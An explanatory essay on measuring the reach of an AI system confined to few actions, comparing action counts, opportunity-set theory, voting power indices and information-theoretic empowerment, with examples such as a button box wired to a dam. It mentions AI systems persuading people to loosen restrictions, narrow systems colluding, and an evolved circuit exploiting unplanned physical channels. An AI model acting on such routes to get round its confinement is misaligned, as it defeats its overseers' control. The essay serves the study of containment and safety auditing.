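# Measuring how far an AI system with few actions can reach into the world

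## What it means to confine a system by its actions

Confining an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its actions means restricting what it can do, rather than its knowledge or goals. For example, a chess program may only be able to name its next move, an office assistant may be able to read a calendar but not change it, and a system on an isolated computer may only be able to answer questions on a screen. The approach appeals to engineers because listing a system's outputs looks easy, while working out the goals of a large AI system remains an unsolved problem.

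Two systems with equally short lists of outputs can still differ enormously in what they could bring about. One can try to measure this difference by counting the available actions, counting the situations they can lead to, or weighing the consequences, but these methods often give different results.

### Actions, states and bits

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, divides the world into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything else. In one example, a program controls a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step, the program chooses the robot's next action based only on whether the battery is high or low.

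Those two battery levels are the model's *states*. A state describes the world, or some modelled part of it, at one moment. An *action* is an output that the system selects at one step, and the *action space* is the set of outputs it can choose from. With a low battery, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. With a high battery, it can only search or wait, because Sutton and Barto consider recharging foolish in that state and leave it out.

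A *transition* is the step from one state to the next. The model assigns each transition a probability, p(s′ | s, a), which is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Recharging takes the robot's battery from low to high with probability 1. Searching with a high battery leaves it high with probability α and drains it to low with probability 1 − α. If the robot searches with a low battery, the battery may die, and a person then has to rescue the robot.

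A *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick its actions, for example "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which we count effects. Changing it can reverse the conclusion about an action space. If the battery starts high, the program cannot strand the robot in one step, but it can in two by searching twice.

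A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so the robot's choice carries at most one bit when the battery is high and about 1.6 bits when it is low. These figures depend only on the number of options, so they would be the same whatever "search" made the robot do.

This model's state records the robot's battery level but leaves out the furniture and the people in the corridor. If a colleague tripped over the robot, that would be an effect in the world that the model does not represent. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres, or choices of where to go, and they leave the answer open. Wherever one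 draws the boundary between agent and environment, it marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may still understand perfectly well what lies beyond it.

### Few actions, or one subject

People who call an AI system "narrow", and therefore safe, may mean that it can do only a few things, or that it models only one subject because its developers trained it on nothing else. A Go program is narrow in both senses, which makes them easy to confuse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) distinguishes the two. It describes narrowing a system's intelligence by training it on a limited dataset for a specific task and, as a further step, limiting its actions to that task, such as driving a car or running an apparatus for drug discovery.

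Either restriction can occur without the other. A self-driving car's software may model little beyond roads and traffic, and it can still kill someone. A system trained on most of what people have written may only be able to output yes or no.

Claims of safety based on confined actions also need different evidence from claims based on a narrow domain. A claim based on confined actions should hold for every policy. Whatever the system has learned and whatever goal it has, no sequence of actions available to it should lead to serious harm within the horizon. Checking this involves examining the system's outputs and what they connect to. A claim based on a narrow domain is about which policies the system is likely to have. The argument is that the system will not find a harmful sequence because it has no model of the things it would need to manipulate. Checking this involves examining the training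 and what the system learned from it, which can be more than its designers intended. Bengio and colleagues think developers might operate narrow agents safely if the limits on their capabilities make the risk small enough, but they think some risk remains, partly because several narrow systems might collude.

### Safety arguments that rest on limited actions

Bengio and colleagues are wary of powerful agents, meaning systems that act in the world to achieve goals. They break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*. They define an AI's affordances as the range of things it can do, and thus its power to achieve its goals. In their view, a system needs all three to pose the dangers that concern them, so removing any one would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop the system.

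To show what a mind without affordances would be like, they point to locked-in syndrome, a paralysis that leaves the mind intact. They write that a person with the condition has zero affordances and cannot act on the world, however intelligent he or she is. This slightly overstates the case, because most people with the syndrome can still move their eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid.

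Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would only estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It would know a great deal about the world, but they give it no goals and very few affordances, because they think safety calls for redundancy. Its set of possible outputs is still large, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. To limit its affordances, they rely on each question having a single correct probability according to the system's model of the world, and on training driving the output towards that value, which leaves the system nothing to choose. They acknowledge that real training only approximates this. It seems, then, that how tightly the system is confined depends on how well the training went, and that the output format alone would not give a guarantee for every policy.

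Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, give a different reason for limiting a system's actions. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level, so they advise policymakers to focus instead on the system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its environment offers, such as internet access or the means to run code. For each affordance, policymakers would ask whether the task requires it, consider every action it could enable (a very long list for something like internet access) along with the bad consequences, and then limit it as far as is feasible.

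Their scheme covers the stakes separately, under deployment context. They count a military system that takes part in targeting as a high-stakes deployment, but not one that transliterates archived military documents. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards. They also expect limits on a system's actions to weaken over time, because restricted systems are less useful and because more advanced systems may persuade people to loosen the limits.

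Neither argument includes a unit for measuring affordances. A system with no affordances would need no unit, but it would also be no use to anyone, and Bengio and colleagues themselves describe affordances as a matter of degree. Once a system has some actions, somebody has to say how much it can do with them and whether that is little enough. The word "thus" in their definition implies that a system's capacity to create outcomes follows from the extent of its actions, but their remarks elsewhere in the paper suggest that it does not follow so easily. They note that a system shut inside an isolated test computer still has some affordances, because it interacts with its human operators. They also do not consider it a severe restriction to let a system act only through the internet, given what human hackers have managed and that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

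### A box with two buttons

An artificial case shows the gap more clearly. Suppose an AI system is in a sealed box, and its only output at each step is to press one of two buttons, A or B. In the first version, the buttons aren't connected to anything. In the second, A switches a lamp on and B switches it off. In the third, A opens the floodgate of a dam above a village and B shuts it.

| The wires lead to | Actions | Bits per step, at most | Distinguishable outcomes | How far apart the outcomes are |
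|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| A lamp | 2 | 1 | 2 | A lit room or a dark one |
| A floodgate | 2 | 1 | 2 | A dry village or a flooded one |

The system has two actions in all three boxes. It could run the same code with the same policy in each, and have no information about which box it is in. The boxes differ only in what lies beyond the buttons, which Sutton and Barto would call the environment.

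*Reach* is a general word for what a system's outputs can bring about, and it doesn't imply any particular measure. The table separates two aspects of reach. *Range* is how many distinguishable outcomes the system can bring about, and it distinguishes the dead box from the other two. *Magnitude* is how far apart those outcomes are, by some stated distance or value, and only magnitude distinguishes the lamp from the dam. A large range does not imply a large magnitude. A box with a thousand buttons that each turned the lamp a slightly different colour would have five hundred times the range of the floodgate box, but it would not endanger the village.

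Both quantities depend on the observer's choices. If the observer counts button positions as part of the state, even the dead box has two outcomes. With a time horizon of one second, the floodgate barely moves, so the observer will put its magnitude close to the lamp's.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) draws nearly the same distinction. It rates an agent's "efficacy", or causal impact, by how much control the agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is for human life. It treats generality, the breadth of what an agent can work on, as a separate dimension. The environment may be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning the agent affects the outside world only through people. On a scale that ends at E.5, an agent with constrained impact gets E.1 in a simulation, E.2 in a mediated environment and E.3 in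 a physical one. An agent with complete command of a simulation also gets E.3.

However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of the lower levels of control combines two different conditions. In their wording, an agent has only a minor impact if it has a limited suite of actions or if its actions have a limited effect. The box on the dam meets the first condition but not the second. By number of actions, the lamp box and the dam box both count as constrained agents in a physical environment and receive E.3, but the dam box's effects would put it at a higher level. This does not invalidate the scheme, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels as heuristics and want a closer analysis of each deployment, but it is a good reason to record range and magnitude separately.

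### A Go program, an oracle and a software agent

Real systems are more complicated than the box on the dam. A Go program picks one of the 361 points on the board, or passes. Its environment is about as well understood as an environment can be, since the rules fix every possible transition from one position to the next and, as Bengio and colleagues remark, fit on a page of code. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the number of possible games above the number of atoms in the universe. The program has far more actions than the box and a far greater range, but a much smaller magnitude, because the worst outcome its moves can cause on the board is a lost game.

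An *oracle* is an AI system whose only actions are answers to questions. Bengio and colleagues describe their Scientist AI as similar to one. An oracle that can answer only yes or no has the same action space as the box, and some designers hope to get a guarantee from such a narrow output. But its answers go to a person, and whether a "yes" has an effect as small as turning on a lamp or as large as opening a floodgate depends on the question and on what that person does next, neither of which is in the oracle's specification.

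Companies now deploy large numbers of software agents, which are language models with a handful of tools for acting on a computer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines an agent's action space as the range of actions it can take, which depends on the tools it may use and its permissions on them. Its example of a small action space is a software engineering agent that can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them, and cannot write files or access the web. Its example of a large one is an agent that can browse the web and write, test and deploy code.

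IMDA advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools to limit the harm it could do. It lists the number of actions as one of several factors in the severity of a failure, along with others such as the tolerance for error in the agent's line of work and whether anyone can undo what the agent did. For example, an agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email it sent to somebody outside the company.

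The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide even to the number of actions it can take. Some agents' main tool is a computer with a browser, which lets them take any action a person could take by scrolling, clicking and typing. An agent with five single-purpose tools may be much more tightly confined than an agent whose one tool is a computer.

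## Counting the available actions

Counting possible outputs instead of tools would at least give the agent with a whole computer a larger number than the agent with five single-purpose tools. Two auditors who agree on what one output is will also get the same total, and they can get it from the interface specification without running the system, understanding its code or modelling the world outside. For the two-button box, they can count two outputs without knowing what the buttons are wired to.

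Two systems can also be compared without counting if one's list of actions contains the other's. If an engineer deletes an action and changes nothing else, the system can't produce any sequence it couldn't produce before, so the worst outcome it could cause is no worse. The likely outcome may be worse, because a dam box without button B can open the floodgate but not shut it. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) treats this kind of ordering, where one set ranks above another only if it contains the other, as the most basic way to compare sets of options, and finds it severely incomplete. It can't rank a Go program against an office assistant, because neither's list contains the other's. Counting is appealing largely because it can rank any two systems.

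### How the count grows

A system with |A| actions at each step can produce |A|^T different sequences over T steps, because each step multiplies the possibilities by |A|. Two buttons allow 2 sequences of one press, 4 of two presses, 1,024 of ten and more than a million of twenty. Thirty-three presses allow about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

A system with few actions can still send complex messages by combining those actions in sequence. A telegraph key has two signals, on and off. Five signals in a row have 32 combinations, enough for the 26 letters plus six for spaces and punctuation, so an operator can send any text. Sending it just takes longer, because each keystroke on a 32-key typewriter takes five signals on the telegraph. The count per step also depends on how the auditor divides the output into steps. To compare two systems fairly, the auditor has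 to count what each can produce in the same amount of time.

The growth makes safety claims harder to check. Three hundred presses of two buttons allow about 10⁹⁰ sequences, far too many to try one by one. There are even more policies if the system can observe anything between presses. Suppose a light on the box is either on or off after each press. Over three presses, the system may have to choose a button in seven situations: one before the first press, two after it and four after the second. That makes 2⁷ = 128 policies, compared with only 8 sequences. So testing alone cannot give an engineer a guarantee that holds for every policy.

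Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a system with |A| actions produces at most T × log₂|A| bits over T steps. This number is also an upper limit on *empowerment*, the capacity in bits of the channel from a system's actions to later states. If we ignore the option to pass, the Go program chooses among 361 points, which is about 8.5 bits per move, or about 1,270 bits over 150 of its own moves. The true figure is somewhat lower because stones fill up the board. If the program moves first and neither side captures anything, it has 361 points to choose from on its first move, 359 on its second and 63 on its 150th, for a total of about 1,140 bits.

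The box on the dam can flood the village with one bit, and even with 150 presses it can produce only 150 bits. An auditor who ranked the two systems by bit count would call the Go program less confined. Its count is at least seven times the box's over equal numbers of steps, and more than a thousand times the box's if the box gets a single press. The ranking is correct as a measure of how many different outputs the systems can produce.

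### Ranking options by number alone

Economists have asked a similar question about people. They call the options a person can choose from an *opportunity set*, and some wanted to measure how much freedom of choice such a set offers. This idea had little role in standard economic theory. Amartya Sen pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* (1987) that, under the theory, a consumer would be just as well off if every option disappeared except the one she was going to pick anyway.

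Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked sets by freedom directly. They assumed three axioms, each of which sounds harmless:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- *Monotonicity*: two options together offer more freedom than either one alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking as it was.

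If the ranking must also be transitive (when A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, then A ranks at least as high as C), the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one based on the number of options alone.

The proof swaps options one at a time. Suppose one commuter can go to work by train or bus, and another can walk or cycle. By the first axiom, {train} and {walk} are equal. By independence, adding the bus to both makes {train, bus} equal to {walk, bus}. The first axiom also makes {bus} equal to {cycle}, and adding walking to both makes {walk, bus} equal to {walk, cycle}. So the two commuters have equal freedom, and the same procedure works for any two sets of the same size. For sets of different sizes, {train, bus} ranks above {bus} by monotonicity. Adding walking to both ranks {train, bus, walk} above {bus, walk}. Since all sets of three are equal, and so are all pairs,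 every set of three ranks above every pair. The same step works at every size.

According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Pattanaik and Xu thought this rule so naive that at least one of its axioms had to be dropped, and they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. They blamed the independence axiom because it ignores how similar options are. By the first axiom, {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom of choice. If a red car is added to both, independence implies that {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} are also equal, although the second traveller has gained only a choice of colour.

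Software agents often have near-duplicates among their actions. An agent may be able to delete a file with one command, or move it to the bin with a second and empty the bin with a third. Removing the first command lowers the count, but the agent can still get rid of the file.

### The value of options, and how different they are

*Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse* (Gekker and Piggins, 2009) recounts Sen's objection that the other two axioms ignore what people prefer. Sen imagined wanting to walk home from the office, and thought it would be absurd to call him just as free if he had to hop home on one leg. One can object to monotonicity in the same way, since permission to hop does not make someone who can already walk any freer.

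Van Hees answers that preferences matter to the value of a person's freedom but not to how much freedom the person has. In his own lecture, Sen had separated the extent of freedom from its importance to a person's well-being. This resembles the distinction between range and magnitude, since a measure can capture range correctly and still omit magnitude.

Foster describes how an evaluator's ranking of sets of options depends on what the evaluator knows about the chooser. An evaluator who knows the chooser's preferences can rank each set by its best option. If the chooser might have any of several preference orderings, the evaluator can call one set better than another only when its best option is at least as good as the other's under every one of them. Foster extends this partial ranking to a complete one, which becomes a count of the options in each set when the chooser might have any possible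 ordering. Counting can therefore be defended as the measure for an evaluator who knows nothing about what the chooser will want.

Someone auditing a large AI system is in a different position. Nobody can reliably work out the system's goals, but the auditor does know that the people outside the box prefer a dry village to a flooded one, whatever those goals are.

The dam example also shows that measuring freedom differs from measuring confinement. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed that a new option adds to a person's freedom only if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else in the set. They proved that this idea conflicts with the axiom that all single-option sets offer equal freedom. Under that axiom, {dry} and {flooded} are equal. But any reasonable person would choose "dry" over "flooded", so adding "dry" to {flooded} increases freedom, while adding "flooded" to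 {dry} leaves it unchanged. Both additions produce the same pair, which would have to offer more freedom than {flooded} and the same amount as {dry}, contradicting the axiom.

Whichever principle one gives up, a theorist of freedom can plausibly ignore an option that no reasonable person would take, but a safety auditor has to count it because the worry is that the system might take it. The worst option in the set therefore matters more for confinement than the best one.

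Another way to fix the count is to ignore preferences and measure how much the options differ. Van Hees assumes a given distance between any two options and uses it to weaken independence. If two sets offer equal freedom, adding the same new option to both adds more freedom to the set it is farther from. If one set already offers more freedom, it still does after the addition, as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. This rule requires a distance from an option to a whole set, and an obvious choice is the distance to the set's nearest member.

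This leads to a contradiction with only four evenly spaced options, such as holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks. The sets {1} and {4} rank equally because neither offers a choice. The three-week holiday is farther from {1} than from {4}, so adding it to both puts {1, 3} above {3, 4}. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest member of each new set, so adding it puts {1, 2, 3} above {2, 3, 4}. Adding the two-week holiday first gives the opposite ranking. It is farther from {4} than from {1}, so {2, 4} ranks above {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then puts {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}.

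Measuring to the farthest member fails in a similar way. Adding up the distances to all the members gives a consistent ranking, but a near-copy of an option at one end of the scale can then add more freedom than a clearly different option in the middle. Van Hees adds an axiom to prevent this, but it leads to contradictions again.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, instead give weights to attributes and define a set's diversity as the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. Suppose "runs on rails" and "is a car" each have a weight of 10, and "is red" and "is blue" each have a weight of 1. Then {train, red car} scores 21 and {blue car, red car} scores 12, because the second car adds only its colour.

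This handles near-duplicates well, but somebody has to choose the attributes and their weights. *Preference diversity* (Ammann and Puppe, 2025) uses the approach to measure how varied a group's preferences are, and offers several models that differ in which properties of a preference count. An auditor who applied it to the two buttons would have to decide whether "changes the water level in the village" is an attribute, and then find out whether button A has it. The measure would then depend on where the wires go, so counting would lose the advantage of needing no model of the world.

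### A vote that could not change the result

Sebastian Bervoets (2006) describes the theory of freedom as usually treating an opportunity set as all the options available to a person, so that choosing an option is enough to get it. A committee member chooses only a vote, and the result also depends on the other members' votes, so two members with the same options can have very different effects on the result.

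The best-known case is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council* gives the votes from 1958: four each for France, Germany and Italy, two each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and one for Luxembourg, 17 in all. In a weighted vote, the Council needed 12 votes to adopt a proposal from the European Commission. Luxembourg could vote yes or no like every other member, but its vote could decide the outcome only if the other supporters held exactly 11 votes. That could never happen, because every other member had an even number of votes.

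Voting theorists call a member in this position a *null player*. They measure less extreme cases with the *Penrose–Banzhaf index*. A member's index is the proportion of all possible combinations of other members voting yes that lose without that member's vote and win with it. With n members, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so the Council had 32. France's vote was decisive in the 10 combinations where the other supporters held between 8 and 11 votes.

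*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (Mayer, 2018) points out that the treaty had a second voting rule, which textbooks often leave out when they report that Luxembourg had zero voting power. On matters that did not require a Commission proposal, a decision needed 12 votes and the approval of at least four of the six countries. The three large countries had 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

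| Member | Votes | Index on a Commission proposal | Index under the four-country rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 10/32 | 9/32 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 6/32 | 7/32 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 1/32 |

Luxembourg could vote on a Commission proposal, but its vote could not change the result. (Mayer notes that every country also had a veto during a transition period that ended in 1965.) Changes elsewhere could give Luxembourg's vote an effect. Mayer considers what would happen if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Luxembourg's index on a Commission proposal would rise from 0 to 6/32, the same as Belgium's, with no change in its own options.

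In 1973, when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 1 in 17 to 2 in 58. Yet its vote could now decide a Commission proposal, because the four largest countries together held 40 votes and a decision needed 41.

The index requires a model of the voting rule, and the usual version treats all combinations of the other votes as equally likely. It also ignores the stakes, so a deciding vote on a trivial regulation counts as much as one on a common currency. Mayer thinks it also misses some of Luxembourg's real influence. The only actions it counts are voting "yes" and voting "no", so it leaves out what Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, did when France boycotted the Council in 1965. He kept the other governments talking, and in 1966 he chaired the meetings in Luxembourg and proposed a compromise.

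### The list and the physical device

Lists of what a machine can do may also be incomplete because the people who write them describe the interface they intended. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) gives an example from electronics. Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs, to look for an oscillator. An oscillator is a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, and the target here was 25,000 swings a second. The circuits had to do this without capacitors, which normally set the timing. Each candidate was a pattern of settings for the electronic switches that connected ten transistors on a board. The computer set up every candidate in real hardware and scored its output.

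Ten of the twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. The researchers examined these circuits with an oscilloscope and found that they seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring formula rewarded a strong output even if it was noise, and the radio signals were steady enough to score well over the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted.

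A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high input resistance. The metal tracks printed on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch attached to them supplied a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In the intended design, an open switch meant only that two points were not connected.

Other circuits depended on equally unlikely parts of the room. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in to measure them, because they used it as a path to earth. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Layzell also simulated versions of one oscillator with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit, but they did not oscillate.

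This experiment shows that a complete and accurate list of settings can fail to describe what the settings do, and that a search process can exploit this gap without any knowledge of radio, as long as the result scores well. Bird and Layzell argue that simulations miss effects like these because experimenters model only the parts of the environment they think are relevant. People who write lists of actions have to make the same judgement. The unplanned channel carried signals into the circuit, however, so the experiment is not an example of a confined system acting on the world through an unlisted output.

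Outputs can differ from their descriptions in the same way. Suppose the box on the dam logs the second at which the system presses a button. The specification lists two actions, but if the system can press A or B at any second within a minute, it has 120 possible outputs, and a single press can carry almost seven bits to anyone who reads the log.

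## Empowerment: how many outcomes the actions can select

The two buttons on a dead box count as two actions, although neither does anything. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv faced the same problem in *Empowerment* (2005), where they sought a general motive that could guide animals and robots without a specific goal. They drew on Othello, where players do better if they keep many moves open. But counting an agent's actions was not enough, because different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results at different times. They therefore treated the path from an agent's actions to its later situation as a communication channel, and measured how much information the channel can carry.

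### Mutual information and channel capacity

The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It starts with *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lamp that is certainly on has an entropy of 0. The *conditional entropy* H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who knows A. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two, or how much one learns about S by finding out A:

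I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose the system in the lamp box presses A or B with equal probability. Someone who doesn't know which button it pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and someone who does know has none, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a loose wire makes the lamp do the opposite of what it should one time in ten, knowing the button leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If the lamp does the opposite half the time, it still goes on and off, but the buttons have no influence on it and the mutual information is zero.

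Mutual information also depends on how often the system uses each button. If it always presses A, the mutual information is zero even with perfect wiring, because nobody was ever in doubt about the lamp. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can achieve:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Capacity therefore depends only on how the system's actions affect outcomes, not on the policy that chooses them. This makes it a promising measure of confinement, since a safety claim based on confined actions should hold for every policy.

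Working out capacity from records of past behaviour can mistake correlation for influence. Suppose the program in a dead box presses A whenever it receives a forecast of rain. The reservoir will tend to rise after A, so the records will show mutual information between the button and the water, although the button does nothing. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), avoids this error by defining the channel through intervention, using the probability of each outcome when someone sets the action independently of everything else.

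### Empowerment over several steps

*Empowerment* over n steps is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the state that follows:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′ | s)

Here s is the state before the first action, S′ is the state after the last action, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the possible action sequences. Klyubin and colleagues stress that the result describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

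In a deterministic world, this formula reduces to counting outcomes. Each sequence leads to exactly one state, so knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, and H(S′ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is zero. The mutual information then equals H(S′), the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is highest when all possible outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by choosing its sequences with suitable probabilities. If the agent can bring about N distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ N bits.

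Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A; S′) also equals H(A) − H(A | S′), which cannot exceed H(A). The entropy of a choice among |A|^T sequences is at most T × log₂|A| bits, so empowerment is at most T × log₂|A| bits, which is the bound from the previous section. Since I(A; S′) cannot exceed H(S′) either, empowerment is also at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of states.

The first bound is often very loose. In one example from Salge and colleagues, an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is. Over five steps it has 3,125 possible action sequences, which gives a bound of 11.6 bits. But many sequences end on the same square. On an open floor the agent can reach only 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits, and walls reduce it further.

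The usual definition assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. An agent that can look at the world between actions may have more influence. Suppose a coin toss before each press decides which button turns the lamp on, and an indicator on the box shows the result. A system that chooses its button without looking has no influence on the lamp, while one that looks first has 1 bit of influence. The bound holds in both cases. On the box from the previous section, three presses allow 128 policies but only 8 sequences. Whatever the chance events, the system can produce only one of those 8 sequences, so the choice of policy cannot convey more than 3 bits to the outcome.

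### Finding the maximum

When actions have uncertain results, one can't simply count the outcomes, and has to search for the best distribution over the actions. The standard method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which needs the probability p(s | a) of each outcome s after each action (or sequence of actions) a. It works as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall, p(s), if the agent chooses its actions with those probabilities.
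3. Give each action a score, d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log [p(s | a) / p(s)]. The score is high if the action leads to outcomes that are otherwise rare.
4. Multiply each action's probability by exp(d(a)), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average score, Σ p(a) d(a), stops changing noticeably. This average is the estimate of the capacity.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example that shows why the search matters. An agent has 100 actions. The first 99 lead to state 1, and the last leads to state 2. The paper uses natural logarithms, so empowerment is measured in *nats* (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

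If the agent chooses each of the 100 actions with equal probability, state 1 has a probability of 0.99 and state 2 has 0.01. Each of the first 99 actions scores log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, and the last scores log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. The average score is the mutual information under uniform choice, about 0.056 nats, which Jung and colleagues give as 0.05. By this measure, the agent appears to have almost no influence.

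The algorithm then multiplies the last action's probability by exp(4.6), which is 100, raising it from 0.01 to 1. The other 99 probabilities rise slightly, to a total of 1. After rescaling, the last action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the other half. Every action now scores log 2, so the average is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. Further rounds change nothing. The agent has two distinct options, and the 98 duplicates don't affect the result.

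Jung and colleagues give a second example that adds randomness and a longer horizon. It has two actions and three states, and state 3 is a trap the agent cannot leave. From state 2, the two actions lead to different states, so over one step the agent has two effective choices. Over five steps it has 32 action sequences, many of which end in the trap. If the agent picks sequences uniformly, its effective number of choices falls to 1.14. The maximum stays at 2, because the best distribution over sequences excludes the redundant ones.

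A safety auditor has the same reason to prefer the maximum. If 99 commands leave the floodgate shut and one opens it, the mutual information under random commands is close to zero, but that does not make the system harmless.

In the version of the computation that Jung and colleagues use for continuous states, the number of calculations in each round grows with the square of the number of action sequences. Choosing between two buttons twenty times gives about a million possible sequences, so each round compares about a trillion pairs.

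### Three boxes with the same count

Empowerment distinguishes the dead two-button box from the other two. The table compares empowerment with the bit count over ten presses, and adds the box with a thousand buttons that each turn the lamp a slightly different colour.

| The buttons control | Bit count, ten presses | Empowerment, ten presses | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 bits | 0 bits | None |
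| A lamp | 10 bits | 1 bit | A dark room |
| A floodgate | 10 bits | 1 bit | A flooded village |
| A lamp with 1,000 colours | 100 bits | 10 bits | An unwanted colour |

The dead box scores zero because its buttons don't affect the state. The lamp and the floodgate each score 1 bit no matter how many times the system presses a button, because only the last press determines the outcome.

Empowerment solves the problem of near-duplicates found in theories of freedom. A software agent with two ways to delete a file scores no higher than it would with one. Klyubin and colleagues group actions that have the same effect into a single "logical action". Empowerment doesn't require anyone to assign weights to the attributes of each option, whereas Nehring and Puppe's theory of diversity does.

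But the floodgate scores the same as the lamp, and the lamp with a thousand colours scores ten times as much as either. The formula contains only probabilities, so replacing "lit" and "dark" with "dry" and "flooded" doesn't change the score. An engineer who tried to make these systems safer by reducing the largest empowerment first would remove colours from the lamp before working on the floodgate.

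Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined empowerment so that it did not depend on anyone's judgement of what is useful. In their account, an animal that can produce a flash of light and see it is more empowered than one that can't, whether or not the flash does it any good. As a measure of confinement, empowerment therefore captures the range of outcomes a system's actions can select, but not how large those outcomes are.

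The same holds for an oracle that answers only yes or no. One answer has an empowerment of at most 1 bit over the whole future of the world, however many people act on it. The oracle can therefore select between at most two outcomes, but they could be as different as war and peace.

### State variables, resolution and horizon

Empowerment has an exact value only once someone decides which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if one records only which page is showing, but different results if one also records what the reader feels.

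This definition of empowerment uses the agent's sensors, so the channel ends at what the agent can perceive. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid with a signal source at the centre. Its only sensor had 16 possible readings, which gave a rough bearing to the source. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the set of up to ten different moves that would give the agent the highest empowerment over four steps. Ten moves over four steps would allow about 13 bits, but 16 sensor readings can carry no more than 4 bits. Near the centre, four moves were enough to reach that limit.

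This choice makes sense for a theory of motivation, but it would be dangerous in a safety audit. The two-button box has no sensors, so by the original definition its empowerment is zero, even when it is wired to the dam and could flood the village. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) distinguishes "observation empowerment", which measures the agent's influence on its own sensors, from "state empowerment", which measures its influence on the state of the environment. An auditor needs the second kind, with a state that includes whatever people want to protect.

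Even then, the result can depend heavily on which variables are chosen. For a Go program, one choice is the final position on the board. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ positions, and the program's empowerment is at most 572 bits. That is about half of the 1,140-bit limit we got by counting its moves, because many orders of play lead to the same position. If we record only whether the program won, its empowerment is at most 1 bit.

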